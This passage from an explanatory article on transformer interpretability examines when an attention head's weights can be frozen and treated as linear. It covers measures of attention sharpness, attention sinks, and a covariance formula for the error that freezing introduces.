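# When an attention pattern can be treated as fixed: near-one-hot and diffuse attention heads

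## What does it mean to treat an attention pattern as fixed?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models, and an attention head is the part of it that carries information from one position in a text to another. Each head computes a set of weights from its input, which set how much each earlier position contributes to the head's output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations trained networks perform, often simplify a head by recording the weights it used on one text and treating them as constants. This makes the head a linear function, which is much easier to trace. However, the simplified head may not respond to small changes as the real one does. How closely the two match may depend on whether the head puts nearly all its weight on one position or spreads it over a whole passage.

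### One attention head, step by step

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Each layer then adds its own results to that vector, and the running total at each position is the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole network in terms of this stream. Attention heads take their input from the stream and add their output back to it, as do the feed-forward (MLP) blocks, which process each position separately. A final matrix converts the stream into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary, from which the model gets its probabilities for the next token.

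Write x_j for the residual stream at position j. A head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value:

q_i = W_Q x_i,  k_j = W_K x_j,  v_j = W_V x_j

The query belongs to the position that receives information. Keys and values belong to the positions that can supply it, which in a GPT-style model are the query position itself and everything before it. The head compares the query with each key and gets an attention score, s_j = q_i · k_j / √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. A function called softmax then converts the scores into attention weights:

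p_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_l exp(s_l)

The weights of one query position are all positive and sum to 1. The head uses them to mix the values:

o = Σ_j p_j v_j

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) wrote the head in this form in *What Does BERT Look At?*, their study of the early transformer BERT. A fourth matrix, W_O, maps o back to the size of the residual stream. All of a head's attention weights on one input form its attention pattern, a table with one row for each query position.

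Take one such row, with three positions to draw on. To keep the arithmetic short, let each value be a single number.

| Position | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 10 | 6.652 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 20 | 4.895 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 30 | 2.701 |
| Sum | | 11.107 | 1.000 | | 14.248 |

If the weights stay constant, raising the value at position 2 from 20 to 24 adds 0.245 × 4 = 0.98 to the output, and lowering the value at position 3 by 5 subtracts 0.45. The output is linear in the values, which here means only that doubling a change doubles its effect and that the effects of changing both values add up.

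Equal changes in a score, by contrast, have unequal effects on the output. If the values stay the same and the score of position 2 rises from 1 to 2, the output rises by 1.70. Three further increases of 1 add 1.81, 1.23 and 0.61. The effects differ because softmax exponentiates the scores, and because any weight that one position gains must come from the others. The head is therefore nonlinear only in how it computes the weights.

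### The QK and OV circuits

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds a method on this separation. It shows that the query and key matrices affect a head's output only through their product, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, and the value and output matrices only through W_OV = W_O W_V. A head therefore consists of a QK circuit, which determines where it attends, and an OV circuit, which determines what it copies from there and what the copy adds to the residual stream.

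*Legible-by-Construction* (2026) restates the QK/OV split almost unchanged and treats the QK half as the readable one because anyone can plot an attention pattern, though the plot shows only the attention weights and not what produced them. Many newer models encode position by rotating queries and keys, which slightly complicates the QK side but leaves the OV side unchanged. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write the QK side as W_Qᵀ R_τ W_K, where R_τ is a rotation that depends on the distance τ between the two positions.

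Elhage and colleagues proposed a thought experiment to justify studying the two circuits separately. A first run of the model records every head's attention pattern, and a second run uses the recorded patterns in place of its own. In the models they studied, which had attention layers but no MLP blocks, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

Linearity lets one multiply out the layers and get a sum of separate paths. For a model with one attention layer, the logits at position i are

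W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_U W_OV^h W_E t_j

Here t_j is the token at position j, W_E is the embedding matrix, W_U is the last matrix, which produces the logits, and A^h_ij is the weight that head h gives to position j. The term before the sum is the direct path, which is the effect of the current token alone on the prediction, as when "Barack" makes "Obama" likely. Each term in the sum is the effect of one earlier token through one head. A model with two layers and one head in each has four paths: the direct one, one through each head alone, and one through both heads in turn. Elhage and colleagues call the path through both heads a virtual attention head, because it behaves like an extra head whose pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices.

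The researchers also used freezing in an experiment. They recorded the attention patterns of a two-layer model, then ran it again with those patterns forced and every head's output replaced with zero, so that only the direct path remained. In each further run they inserted the head outputs saved from the run before, which let information pass through one more head in sequence. Paths through two heads improved the model's predictions only slightly, so the researchers concentrated on single heads. They needed to force the patterns because removing an early head's output would otherwise also change where later heads attend, and the test would not have separated the two effects.

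Freezing the attention patterns makes the heads linear in their values, but it does not by itself make a full-sized model linear. The MLP blocks remain nonlinear. Layer normalisation also divides each vector by a measure of its own spread, and this step is linear only if the analyst holds the divisor constant as well.

### What counts as fixed-pattern analysis

Fixed-pattern analysis here means any analysis that holds attention weights at the values they had on the studied input and treats the head as linear. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls this a standard approach and explains that it splits the work into two steps: understanding the model's behaviour given the attention patterns, then understanding why the model attends to those positions. The paper's attribution graphs, which show how parts of a model influence one another on a given prompt, are computed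 with attention patterns and normalisation divisors frozen. The practice has since spread beyond text. *DifFRACT* (2026) stores the attention weights and treats them as constants when tracing computations inside an image generator.

In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) test a stronger idea with a similar name, which is to give a head one pattern for all inputs. Halfway through training, they pick the heads whose patterns vary least from text to text and permanently replace each pattern with an approximation of its average. When they did this to a quarter of the heads in a model with 124 million parameters, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) rose by only 0.77%. They were testing whether a head needs its input to set its weights. Fixed-pattern analysis doesn't assume that a head can ignore its input, because it uses newly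 recorded weights for each text. A head may attend to quite different places in two texts, yet its pattern in each may barely change under a small disturbance.

### Three meanings of "valid"

Suppose an analyst freezes a head and somebody asks whether the resulting account is valid. The question could be about reproduction, prediction or explanation.

Reproduction means that the frozen head gives the right output on the studied input. Every frozen head does this exactly, so passing the test is no evidence about any particular head. Here, putting the recorded weights and the original values back into the formula gives 14.248 again. Ameisen and colleagues make a related point about their simplified model, which they also correct for errors elsewhere in the network. Its outputs match those of the original exactly on the chosen prompt, but this does not guarantee that the two models use the same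 mechanism. To check, the researchers perturb both models and compare the responses.

That comparison tests how well frozen weights predict the effect of a perturbation, which is a change to the residual stream that feeds the head, such as adding a vector to the stream or switching off an earlier component. The key and value at position j are both computed from x_j, so a perturbation usually changes the score as well as the value. Suppose one raises the value at position 2 from 20 to 24 and the score from 1 to 1.5. With frozen weights, the analyst predicts that the head's output will rise by 0.98. It actually rises by 2.18, because position 2 now also has a larger share of the attention. The difference, 1.20, is the fixed-pattern error.

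Even when the perturbation is a tenth of the size, the frozen head misses over 40% of the effect, predicting a change of 0.098 when the true change is 0.173. Ameisen and colleagues compare their simplified model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and becomes less accurate further away. A first-order Taylor approximation has the correct slope at that point, but a frozen head may not, because freezing leaves out whatever part of the slope comes from changes in the weights. If a perturbation doesn't change the weights, the frozen prediction is exact however large the perturbation is. The main question here is when the prediction succeeds, which depends on the head, the input and the direction of the change.

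Explaining a behaviour is different from tracing or predicting it. If a head copies a name from twenty tokens back, an analyst who freezes its pattern can follow the name from its source to the output, and perhaps correctly predict the effect of a slightly different name, without learning why the head attended to that position. *DifFRACT* lists this as a limitation of its method, which shows where information flows through attention but not why the model attends where it does. Whether such an account explains the behaviour is a separate question, answered later.

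### A head that looks back one token and a head that averages

GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, contains good examples of both shapes of attention. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) identifies its head 4.11 (layer 4, head 11, counting from zero) as a previous-token head. Such a head attends mainly to the token just before the current one and copies information about it forward. In "Aunt Sally", the head adds a record to the residual stream at "Sally" that "Aunt" came before, and later heads can use this record. Induction heads, for example, attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy it. Elhage and colleagues found that the induction heads in their two-layer model depended on a previous-token head in the layer below. When a previous-token head puts almost all its weight, say 0.98, on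 one position, its attention row is near-one-hot and its output is close to a copy of a single value.

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied the opposite kind of head, with diffuse attention, in the first layer of the same model. Six of these heads have weights that fall off slowly with distance, so each roughly averages over a long stretch of text. Together they give the following MLP block an approximately linear summary of the passage. One neuron in that block separates Commonwealth from American English. Words such as "colour", "centre" and "London" push its input one way, and "color", "center" and "Texas" push it the other. The evidence accumulates over the passage, so no single word needs to have a large effect. Clark and colleagues had seen similar heads in BERT that typically gave no word more than 10% of their attention, and likened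 their output to a bag of vectors.

Few heads are purely near-one-hot or purely diffuse. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the clearest previous-token head places on average only around 60% of its attention on the previous token, and part of the rest goes to punctuation and other syntax boundaries. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, a larger model, by target. The previous token was the leading target for 214 heads, but nearly every head mixed several operations. The terms near-one-hot and diffuse are therefore safer to apply to single rows of attention than to whole heads. The same head can produce a sharp row at one token and a broad one at the next, or a near-tie, in which two or a few positions share most of the weight.

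## How is the sharpness of a head measured, and how sharp are real heads?

An attention row can fall anywhere from near-one-hot to diffuse. Researchers measure its sharpness in several ways, and two common measures can rank the same pair of rows in opposite orders. Published figures are also in different units and come from texts of different lengths, so they need some conversion before they can be compared.

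### Measures for a single row

The maximum weight is the largest attention weight in the row. It equals 1 if all the weight is on one position and 1/N if the weight is spread evenly over N positions. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita et al., 2019), an early study of translation models, averaged the maximum weight over many rows and called the result a head's confidence. The maximum weight doesn't show how the rest of the weight is distributed. If a row has 0.6 on its top position, the other 0.4 may be on one other position, which makes the row a near-tie, or scattered over a thousand positions.

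Entropy uses every weight in the row:

H = −Σ_j p_j ln p_j

The entropy H of an attention row is 0 if the row is one-hot and ln N if its weight is spread evenly over N positions. The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base-2 logarithms, and one nat is 1.44 bits. The maximum weight in a row is at least exp(−H), with H in nats. The drawback of entropy is that a great many tiny weights can make it high even if together they hold little of the attention.

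The exponential of the entropy, exp(H), gives the effective number of positions. A row that spreads its attention evenly over k positions, with none on the others, has an effective number of exactly k. Since exp(H) ranks rows in the same order as H, it has the same drawback, but it is easier to picture and does not depend on the unit of entropy.

Raw entropy tends to grow as the text gets longer, because there are more positions to attend to. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides it by ln N, where N is the number of available positions, to get a normalised entropy between 0 and 1. But the result then depends on positions that receive no attention. An even split between two positions has a normalised entropy of 1 if only those two are available, and 0.10 if 1,000 are.

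The last measure is the inverse of the sum of squared weights, 1/Σ_j p_j². It also equals k when the weights are spread evenly over k positions. Squaring makes small weights count for almost nothing, so this measure mainly reflects the few largest weights and misses a long tail of small ones. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses its logarithm, the order-2 Rényi entropy, because it is related to the softmax Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the attention weights with respect to the scores. The diagonal of that matrix sums to 1 − Σ_j p_j².

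None of these measures depends on which positions receive the weight, so a row with all its weight on the previous token gets the same result as a row with all its weight on the first token of the text. The measures also ignore the value vectors, so they don't show how much each position adds to the head's output.

### Two rows that the measures rank differently

Suppose row A puts 0.9 of its attention on one token and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over 1,000 others. Row B puts 0.6 on one token and 0.4 on another.

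| Measure | Row A | Row B | Sharper row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum weight | 0.90 | 0.60 | A |
| Entropy, in nats | 1.02 | 0.67 | B |
| Effective number, exp(H) | 2.76 | 1.96 | B |
| 1 / sum of squared weights | 1.23 | 1.92 | A |
| Normalised entropy, if B has 2 positions | 0.15 | 0.97 | A |
| Normalised entropy, if B has 1,001 positions | 0.15 | 0.10 | B |

About 90% of A's entropy comes from its tail. The top token contributes 0.09 nats and the 1,000 others contribute 0.92, although each of them holds only one ten-thousandth of the attention. If the tail's 0.1 of the attention went to a single token instead, the entropy would drop to 0.33 nats, while the inverse sum of squares would only fall from 1.23 to 1.22.

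Either row can be sharper by normalised entropy, depending on the context lengths. By this measure, A is sharper only if B has 97 or fewer positions to attend to. When both rows have the same context length, dividing by ln N scales both entropies by the same factor, so B stays sharper. An analyst who reports normalised entropy should therefore also report the context length.

Both rankings are reasonable, since A puts more weight on its top token and B draws on fewer tokens. Reporting both the maximum weight and the effective number captures this difference. The values are 0.90 and 2.8 for A, and 0.60 and 2.0 for B.

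### Why a head has no single sharpness

In a GPT-style model, the i-th token can attend to only i positions, so the entropy of its attention row cannot exceed ln i. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row is exactly one-hot in every head. A head that always spread its attention evenly would average 5.94 nats over a text of 1,024 tokens, but only 3.21 nats over a text of 64. Heads measured on short texts will tend to look sharper for this reason alone.

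The attention a head gives a token also depends on the wording of the text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the AI company Anthropic for seeing what a head does across many texts. One example is a middle-layer head in the model Claude Haiku 3.5, run on a passage about a trip to Zambia. At "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", the head put 0.87 of its attention on an unremarkable "a" earlier in the passage. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the weight on that token fell to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. The lost weight may have spread out or gathered on another token, but either way the 0.87 figure applies only to the original prompt.

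A head can also do several unrelated jobs. Earlier work identified a head in the same model that helps compute the width of a line of text by attending from one newline to the one before. Luger and colleagues found that this head does two other things. The model's tokenizer splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. When the researchers tried one year after another in a fixed prompt, it did this strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The head also often attends from a later piece of a long word to an earlier one, for example from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability". A single sharpness number for this head would combine rows from all three jobs with rows where none of them applies.

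A mean entropy can also mislead when a head's rows differ widely. If half of the rows have an entropy of 0 and half have 6 nats, the mean is 3 nats, which describes none of them. Li, Wu and colleagues average the attention weights of all the heads in a layer before taking the entropy. This measures the breadth of the layer and usually gives a higher figure than the mean entropy of its heads. For example, two heads that each put all their weight on a single token both have an entropy of 0, but if those tokens differ, the averaged weights are split evenly between them and have an entropy of 0.69 nats.

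Some heads stay sharp or diffuse across texts. In *Sparse Growing Transformer*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the normalised entropy of the last token's row in each of the 448 heads of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on 11 tasks ranging from arithmetic to long documents. Four heads stayed above 0.5 on every task, three stayed below 0.06, and the other 441 did neither.

The word "diffuse" has more than one meaning in this literature. Oskin uses it for the mixed heads of Mistral-7B, in which no single operation, such as reading the previous token, accounts for most of the attention. A head could put its full weight on one token in every row and still be diffuse in this sense, if that token was sometimes the previous one and sometimes a distant one.

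### Measured entropies

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, which has half as many layers and was trained to imitate GPT-2. On 1,000 children's stories of 64 to 256 tokens, the mean entropy of a head was 2.001 bits (1.39 nats) in GPT-2 and 2.094 bits (1.45 nats) in DistilGPT-2, or about four effective positions in both models. A head that always attended evenly would average between 4.6 and 6.6 bits on texts of these lengths, so the typical row was much more concentrated than an even one but well short of one-hot.

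The figures are higher in a model that Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi (2026), in *Gated Recurrent Transformers*, built to run the same five layers six times in succession. The mean entropy of the 100 heads in these layers was 3.00 nats on the first pass, or about 20 effective positions. (The researchers trained the model on sequences of 1,024 tokens, and longer texts may explain part of the difference from GPT-2.) They sorted the heads as follows:

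| Group | Criterion | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | entropy below 1.0 nats | 2 |
| Previous-token | over 0.35 of attention on the previous token | 3 |
| Self-attending | over 0.35 of attention on the query's own token | 2 |
| Broad | entropy above 4.0 nats | 7 |
| General | none of the above | 86 |

The thresholds are loose, since an entropy of 1.0 nats guarantees a maximum weight of only 0.37. At the extremes, one head had an entropy of 0.298 nats and put 0.878 of its attention on the previous token, while another had an entropy of 4.87 nats, equivalent to an even spread over 130 positions. The paper's closing summary gives different counts (14 previous-token heads, 11 self-attending and 8 broad), so the classification is only a rough guide. By either count, most heads fit none of the groups.

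The five layers have the same weights on every pass, so any change in their attention must come from the input. Mean entropy fell from 3.00 nats on the first pass to 2.77 on the fourth, then rose to 2.82. Individual heads largely kept their roles across passes.

In ordinary models, entropy rises and falls with depth. In two Qwen3 models and LLaMA3.2-1B, Chen and colleagues found that normalised entropy drops sharply in the first layers, rises and then declines through the middle, and rises again near the end before a final fall. The four heads that stayed broad on every task were all in the first two layers. In a model the researchers trained themselves, every head in the first layer kept a normalised entropy close to 1 throughout training. This fits the averaging heads Gibson found in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. How much the layers differ depends on the model. *Entropy and Attention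 Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the standard deviation of entropy across layers is almost twice as large in Qwen-1.7B as in DeepSeek-1.5B.

### Attention on the first token

In large models, much of the sharpness comes from heads that put most of their attention on the first token, which is often a beginning-of-text marker with no content of its own. Researchers call a token that attracts attention this way an attention sink. Clark and colleagues had already noticed something similar in BERT in 2019, where heads seemed to attend to certain tokens as a way of doing nothing.

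Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, averaged the weight that each head in the Llama 3.1 models gives to the first token. The average was above 0.8 for 46% of heads in the 8B-parameter model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. A row's maximum weight is at least as large as its weight on the first token, so the average maximum weight of these heads is also above 0.8. Near-one-hot rows are therefore very common in the largest of these models, but in most of them the largest weight is on the first token.

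Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, found that 139 of the 384 heads in BLOOM-1b7, an older open model, give the first token more than half their attention on average. Schallon reports a split between heads near 0 and heads above 0.8, with very few in between. But the same paper describes 18 heads with averages from 0.17 to 0.67, so the split cannot be quite that clean. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026), which plots entropy for each query, shows even sharper heads, whose entropy always stays below about 0.00001. A row with entropy that low must have a maximum weight above 0.999999.

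The first token is not the only sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports others in DeepSeek-14B, including chat-template tokens, which start to resemble the first token only after layer 22. Oskin defined sinks broadly, including newlines and the first 64 positions, and found that they received 60% of all attention in Mistral-7B. The share was 84% in one early layer and between 35% and 39% in two others. Yet the median head put at least 90% of its attention on sinks for only 3.8% of queries, and a quarter of heads did so for 22.6% or more. The same head may therefore attend almost entirely to sinks for one query and to other tokens for the next.

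Barbero and colleagues describe a clear example of a sharp head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it very sharply, and otherwise it attends to the beginning-of-text marker. Attention is sharp in both cases, but attending to the marker adds very little to the residual stream because the marker's value vector is short. It was the shortest of those the researchers plotted, and the apostrophe's was the longest.

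*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) turns this into a formula. Let s be the weight on the first token, and assume that its value is close to zero. The output of the head is then approximately

o ≈ (1 − s) Σ_j r_j v_j

where the sum runs over the other tokens and r_j = p_j / (1 − s) is their share of the remaining attention. The factor 1 − s works like a volume control. Suppose that the token with 0.9 of the attention in row A is the first token. The head's output is then a tenth of the plain average of 1,000 values, which is what a diffuse head would produce at low volume. The entropy separates in the same way. If H_r is the entropy of the shares r_j, then

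H = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s) + (1 − s) H_r

For row A this is 0.33 + 0.1 × 6.91 = 1.02 nats. The total reflects little of the row's breadth because H_r is multiplied by only 0.1. Such a row is therefore worth measuring twice, once as it stands and once with the first token removed and the other weights rescaled to sum to 1. Row A has 2.8 effective positions on the first measurement and 1,000 on the second.

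Several experiments suggest that attention to sinks often does little. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers removed heads one at a time from three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Removing the heads that attended most to the first token hardly changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Chen and colleagues switched off the three consistently sharp heads in Qwen3-0.6B, which they describe as mostly sinks, and the score on a mathematics test fell from 27 to 25. Switching off the four broad heads lowered it to 5. That larger drop may be due as much to the broad heads' position as to their breadth, because three of them are in the first layer and none of the control groups removed more than one head from that layer.

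The first token's value vector is small but not zero. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) measured how much each token adds to an attention layer's output in the direction of that output. In Llama 3.1 8B, the attention weight explained 45% of the variance in this contribution for ordinary tokens but only 8% for the first token, so a high weight on the first token is a poor guide to its effect. Yet as they shrank the first token's value vectors towards zero in layers 2 to 30, the model became steadily worse at predicting text. They found that these vectors tend to point away from those of other tokens, and argue that the first token's vectors cancel some of the noise from many small attention weights.

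These results are compatible with the ones from removing heads, because removing one head does little harm, while changing the first token's value in nearly every layer affects hundreds of heads at once. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which covers models that handle other media besides text, describes the sink's value as a bias shared by all positions. We would expect this in a GPT-style model because the first token cannot attend to anything after it. If every text begins with the same marker, the marker's value in a given head is the same for every text. Attending to the marker therefore adds a fixed vector that contains no information about the passage, although how much of that vector the head adds still depends on the passage.

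## What error does freezing the pattern make?

In the three-position example at the start, freezing the weights caused an error of 1.20. A short formula gives this error for any row, using only the attention weights, the values, and how much the perturbation changes each score.

### From score changes to weight changes

Suppose a perturbation changes the score of position j by d_j. (This is unrelated to the d in 1/√d. To keep the two apart, the formulas below count the factor 1/√d as part of the query.) The new weight is

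p′_j = exp(s_j + d_j) / Σ_l exp(s_l + d_l)

Because exp(s_j + d_j) equals exp(s_j) exp(d_j), one can divide the top and bottom by the old sum, Σ_l exp(s_l), and get

p′_j = p_j exp(d_j) / Σ_l p_l exp(d_l)

The original scores no longer appear. Each new weight is the old weight times exp(d_j), rescaled so that the row sums to 1. The denominator is E_p[exp(d)], where E_p is the average over the row, weighted by the old attention weights.

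The perturbation may also change the values, from v_j to v′_j. The real head's output then changes by Σ_j p′_j v′_j − Σ_j p_j v_j, while the frozen head predicts Σ_j p_j v′_j − Σ_j p_j v_j. Subtracting the second from the first gives the fixed-pattern error:

error = Σ_j (p′_j − p_j) v′_j

### The error is a covariance

If a shop's sales of expensive goods grow faster than its sales of cheap ones, the average price per item sold rises, even though every price has stayed the same. The average does not change if all sales grow by the same percentage, or if all the goods cost the same. The change depends on whether the goods with the fastest-growing sales are also the expensive ones, which covariance measures.

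The weights in an attention row correspond to the shares of sales, and the values correspond to the prices. The covariance of score changes and values, Cov_p(d, v), is the attention-weighted average of each position's deviation in score change times its deviation in value, where both deviations are measured from the attention-weighted averages. It is positive if scores rise most where values are above average, and negative if they rise most where values are below average.

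If the values stay the same, the error is exactly

Cov_p(exp(d), v) / E_p[exp(d)]

To see why, put the new weights into the error formula. The new output is E_p[exp(d) v] / E_p[exp(d)] and the old one is E_p[v]. Over a common denominator, their difference is

(E_p[exp(d) v] − E_p[exp(d)] E_p[v]) / E_p[exp(d)]

and the top line is the definition of a covariance. If the values change too, the same formula holds with v′ in place of v.

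In the three-position example, only the score of position 2 changed, by 0.5, so exp(d) is 1.649 at position 2 and 1 at the others. Its average is 1.159. The covariance of exp(d) with the new values (10, 24 and 30) is 1.393, and dividing this by the average gives 1.393 / 1.159 = 1.20, as before.

For a small perturbation, exp(d_j) is close to 1 + d_j, the denominator is close to 1, and the new values are close to the old ones. To first order, the error is therefore

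Cov_p(d, v)

In the example, this gives an error of 0.70, well short of the exact error of 1.20. For a perturbation a tenth of the size, it gives 0.070, and the exact error is 0.075. The frozen head still misses 42% of the effect as the perturbation approaches zero.

If only position j's score changes, the first-order error is p_j d_j (v_j − o), where p_j is the position's attention weight, d_j is the change in its score, v_j is its value, and o is the head's current output. A position with a large weight can therefore add little error if its value is close to o. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) derives the same expression for the training loss, with a position's effect on the loss in place of its value.

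The covariance can also be written as a sum over pairs of positions:

Cov_p(d, v) = Σ_(pairs j, l) p_j p_l (d_j − d_l)(v_j − v_l)

A pair of positions contributes to the first-order error only if both have weight, their scores change by different amounts and their values differ. The covariance cannot exceed the standard deviation of the score changes times that of the values, both computed using the attention weights. In the example, this limit is 1.40, twice the actual first-order error.

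In a real attention head, the values are vectors, and the formulas apply to each coordinate separately or to any single direction. So an analyst who cares only about the head's effect on one logit can replace each value with its contribution to that logit.

### The same identity in evolutionary biology

Biologists know this formula as the Price equation, after George Price. Frank (2012) derives it in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* for a population of several types, each with a frequency, a fitness and a trait such as body size. Natural selection multiplies each frequency by the type's fitness and rescales, as a perturbation multiplies each attention weight by exp(d_j) and rescales. The average trait changes by the covariance of fitness and trait, divided by the average fitness.

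The full Price equation also allows the trait itself to change between generations. In the notation of attention, it splits the total change in output into

Σ_j (p′_j − p_j) v_j + Σ_j p′_j (v′_j − v_j)

The second sum uses the new weights, whereas a frozen head multiplies value changes by the old weights. The fixed-pattern error is therefore the first sum plus an extra term, Σ_j (p′_j − p_j)(v′_j − v_j). In the three-position example, the first sum is 0.79 and the extra term is 0.41, for a total error of 1.20. The extra term does not appear in the first-order formula because each part of it is a product of two changes, so it shrinks about a hundredfold when the perturbation shrinks tenfold.

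Critics of the Price equation, including Martin Nowak and Matthijs van Veelen, object that it is a tautology, not a model. Frank accepts that it is only an identity, but argues that identities are useful when they reveal relations that were hard to see. Both points apply to attention. The covariance formula gives the error once the analyst knows the score changes, but it does not predict those changes, which depend on the QK circuit and the perturbation. It also covers only one step, because each perturbation changes the row's weights and the next one needs a new covariance.

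### A two-position example

With only two positions, the error is the weight that moves between them times the difference between their values. The table shows how much weight moves when the score of the first position falls relative to the second.

| Weights before | Fall in score gap | Weight moved | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0021 | 0.0020 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 |
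| 0.98 / 0.02 | 1 | 0.033 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 | 0.231 | 0.250 |

To first order, the weight moved is p_1 p_2 times the fall in the gap. The product p_1 p_2 is 0.25 for the even row and 0.0196 for the sharp one, so a very small perturbation moves about 13 times as much weight in the even row. When the gap falls by 1, the ratio is only 7, because the sharp row becomes more sensitive as its top position loses weight, while the even row starts at its most sensitive. Much larger falls can make the sharp row switch to the other position, as the next section discusses.

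The error these shifts cause depends on how far apart the values are. If the values are 10 and 20 in both rows and the score gap falls by 1, the error is 0.33 in the sharp row and 2.31 in the even one. But if the sharp row's values are 10 and 110, its error is 3.26, more than the even row's.

A small error can also be large compared with the output. Suppose the position with 0.98 of the weight is an attention sink with a value of 0, and the other position has a value of 20. The output is 0.40. If the gap falls by 1, only 0.033 of the weight moves, but the output more than doubles to 1.05. In an even row with the same two values, the same change would raise the output from 10 to 14.6, an increase of 46%.

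### Queries, keys and values

The score changes d_j can come from the query or the keys. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (Menary, Kaski and Freitas, 2024) works out the effect of each separately. Its Theorem 4 covers very small, independent perturbations of a head's query, keys and messages, where a message is a value multiplied by the output matrix, m_j = W_O v_j. The table restates the theorem using covariances.

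| What changes | First-order change in output | Does freezing keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Query, by δq | Cov_p(k · δq, m) | No |
| Keys, by δk_j | Cov_p(q · δk, m) | No |
| Messages, by δm_j | E_p[δm] | Yes |

The first two lines are the first-order error from above. Changing the query by δq changes the score of position j by k_j · δq, and changing the key at position j by δk_j changes that score by q · δk_j. The third line is the weighted average that a frozen head computes.

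In a real model these perturbations are not independent, because one change to the residual stream can alter all three. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, therefore differentiate the head with respect to its inputs. Let ε_j be a small change in the input x_j, and let μ = Σ_j p_j x_j be the attention-weighted average of the inputs. For query position i, the change in output is the sum of three terms:

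1. W_V Σ_j p_j (x_j − μ)(q_i · W_K ε_j), because the keys change
2. W_V Σ_j p_j ε_j, because the values change
3. W_V Σ_j p_j (x_j − μ)(k_j · W_Q ε_i), because the query changes

Freezing keeps only the second term. The other two both contain x_j − μ, the difference between an input and the average input, so they depend on how much the attended inputs vary. (The inputs here are the vectors after layer normalisation, which has its own derivative.)

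Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, had earlier identified this variation as a covariance matrix:

C = Σ_j p_j (x_j − μ)(x_j − μ)ᵀ

In terms of C, the query term is W_V C W_Kᵀ W_Q ε_i. When every input is a single number, C is the variance of the inputs under the attention weights, and it is zero only if all the inputs are equal. Kim and colleagues used this variance to prove that attention's sensitivity has no global limit. A later section discusses this result.

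A large C does not necessarily cause a large error. When the query changes, the error depends on W_V C W_Kᵀ, the covariance between values and keys. This can be small even when the inputs vary widely, because W_K and W_V may respond to different parts of the input. *Jeva* (2026), which analyses a related attention design, notes that this matrix need not be symmetric or positive semidefinite, so it does not behave like a variance, which can never be negative. The terms that freezing leaves out may therefore add to the frozen prediction or partly cancel it. The paper also shows that if keys have length at most 1, values have length at most R_v, and scores are divided by a temperature τ, the output changes by at most R_v/τ per unit of change in the query, however the attention weights in the row are distributed.

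The query term can account for the entire change in output. *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (Agarwal, Mavani and colleagues, 2026) studies a head in which each position attends only to earlier positions and not to itself. Changing the current token then changes the query but none of the keys or values, so the predicted change in output is zero if the pattern is frozen. If every vector is a single number and each value equals its input, the true rate of change is a · Var_p(v), where a is the product of the query and key weights and can be positive or negative.

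The terms that freezing omits also cause problems for methods that divide a model's output among its input tokens. One such method, Gradient × Input, multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) shows that in an attention head these products need not add up to the output, because the derivative includes the effect of the inputs on the weights. With frozen weights, the contributions p_j v_j always add up to the output, but this shows only that they reproduce it, not that they predict how it changes when the inputs change.

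### Sensitivity and the length of the text

Castin and colleagues also asked how sensitive attention can become as a text gets longer. They measured sensitivity by the local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which a head or layer can magnify a very small perturbation. Both the perturbation and its effect are measured over all positions together. For a GPT-style head reading n tokens, they prove that it is at most

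√3 ‖W_V‖ · √(‖A‖² R⁴ (n + 1) + n)

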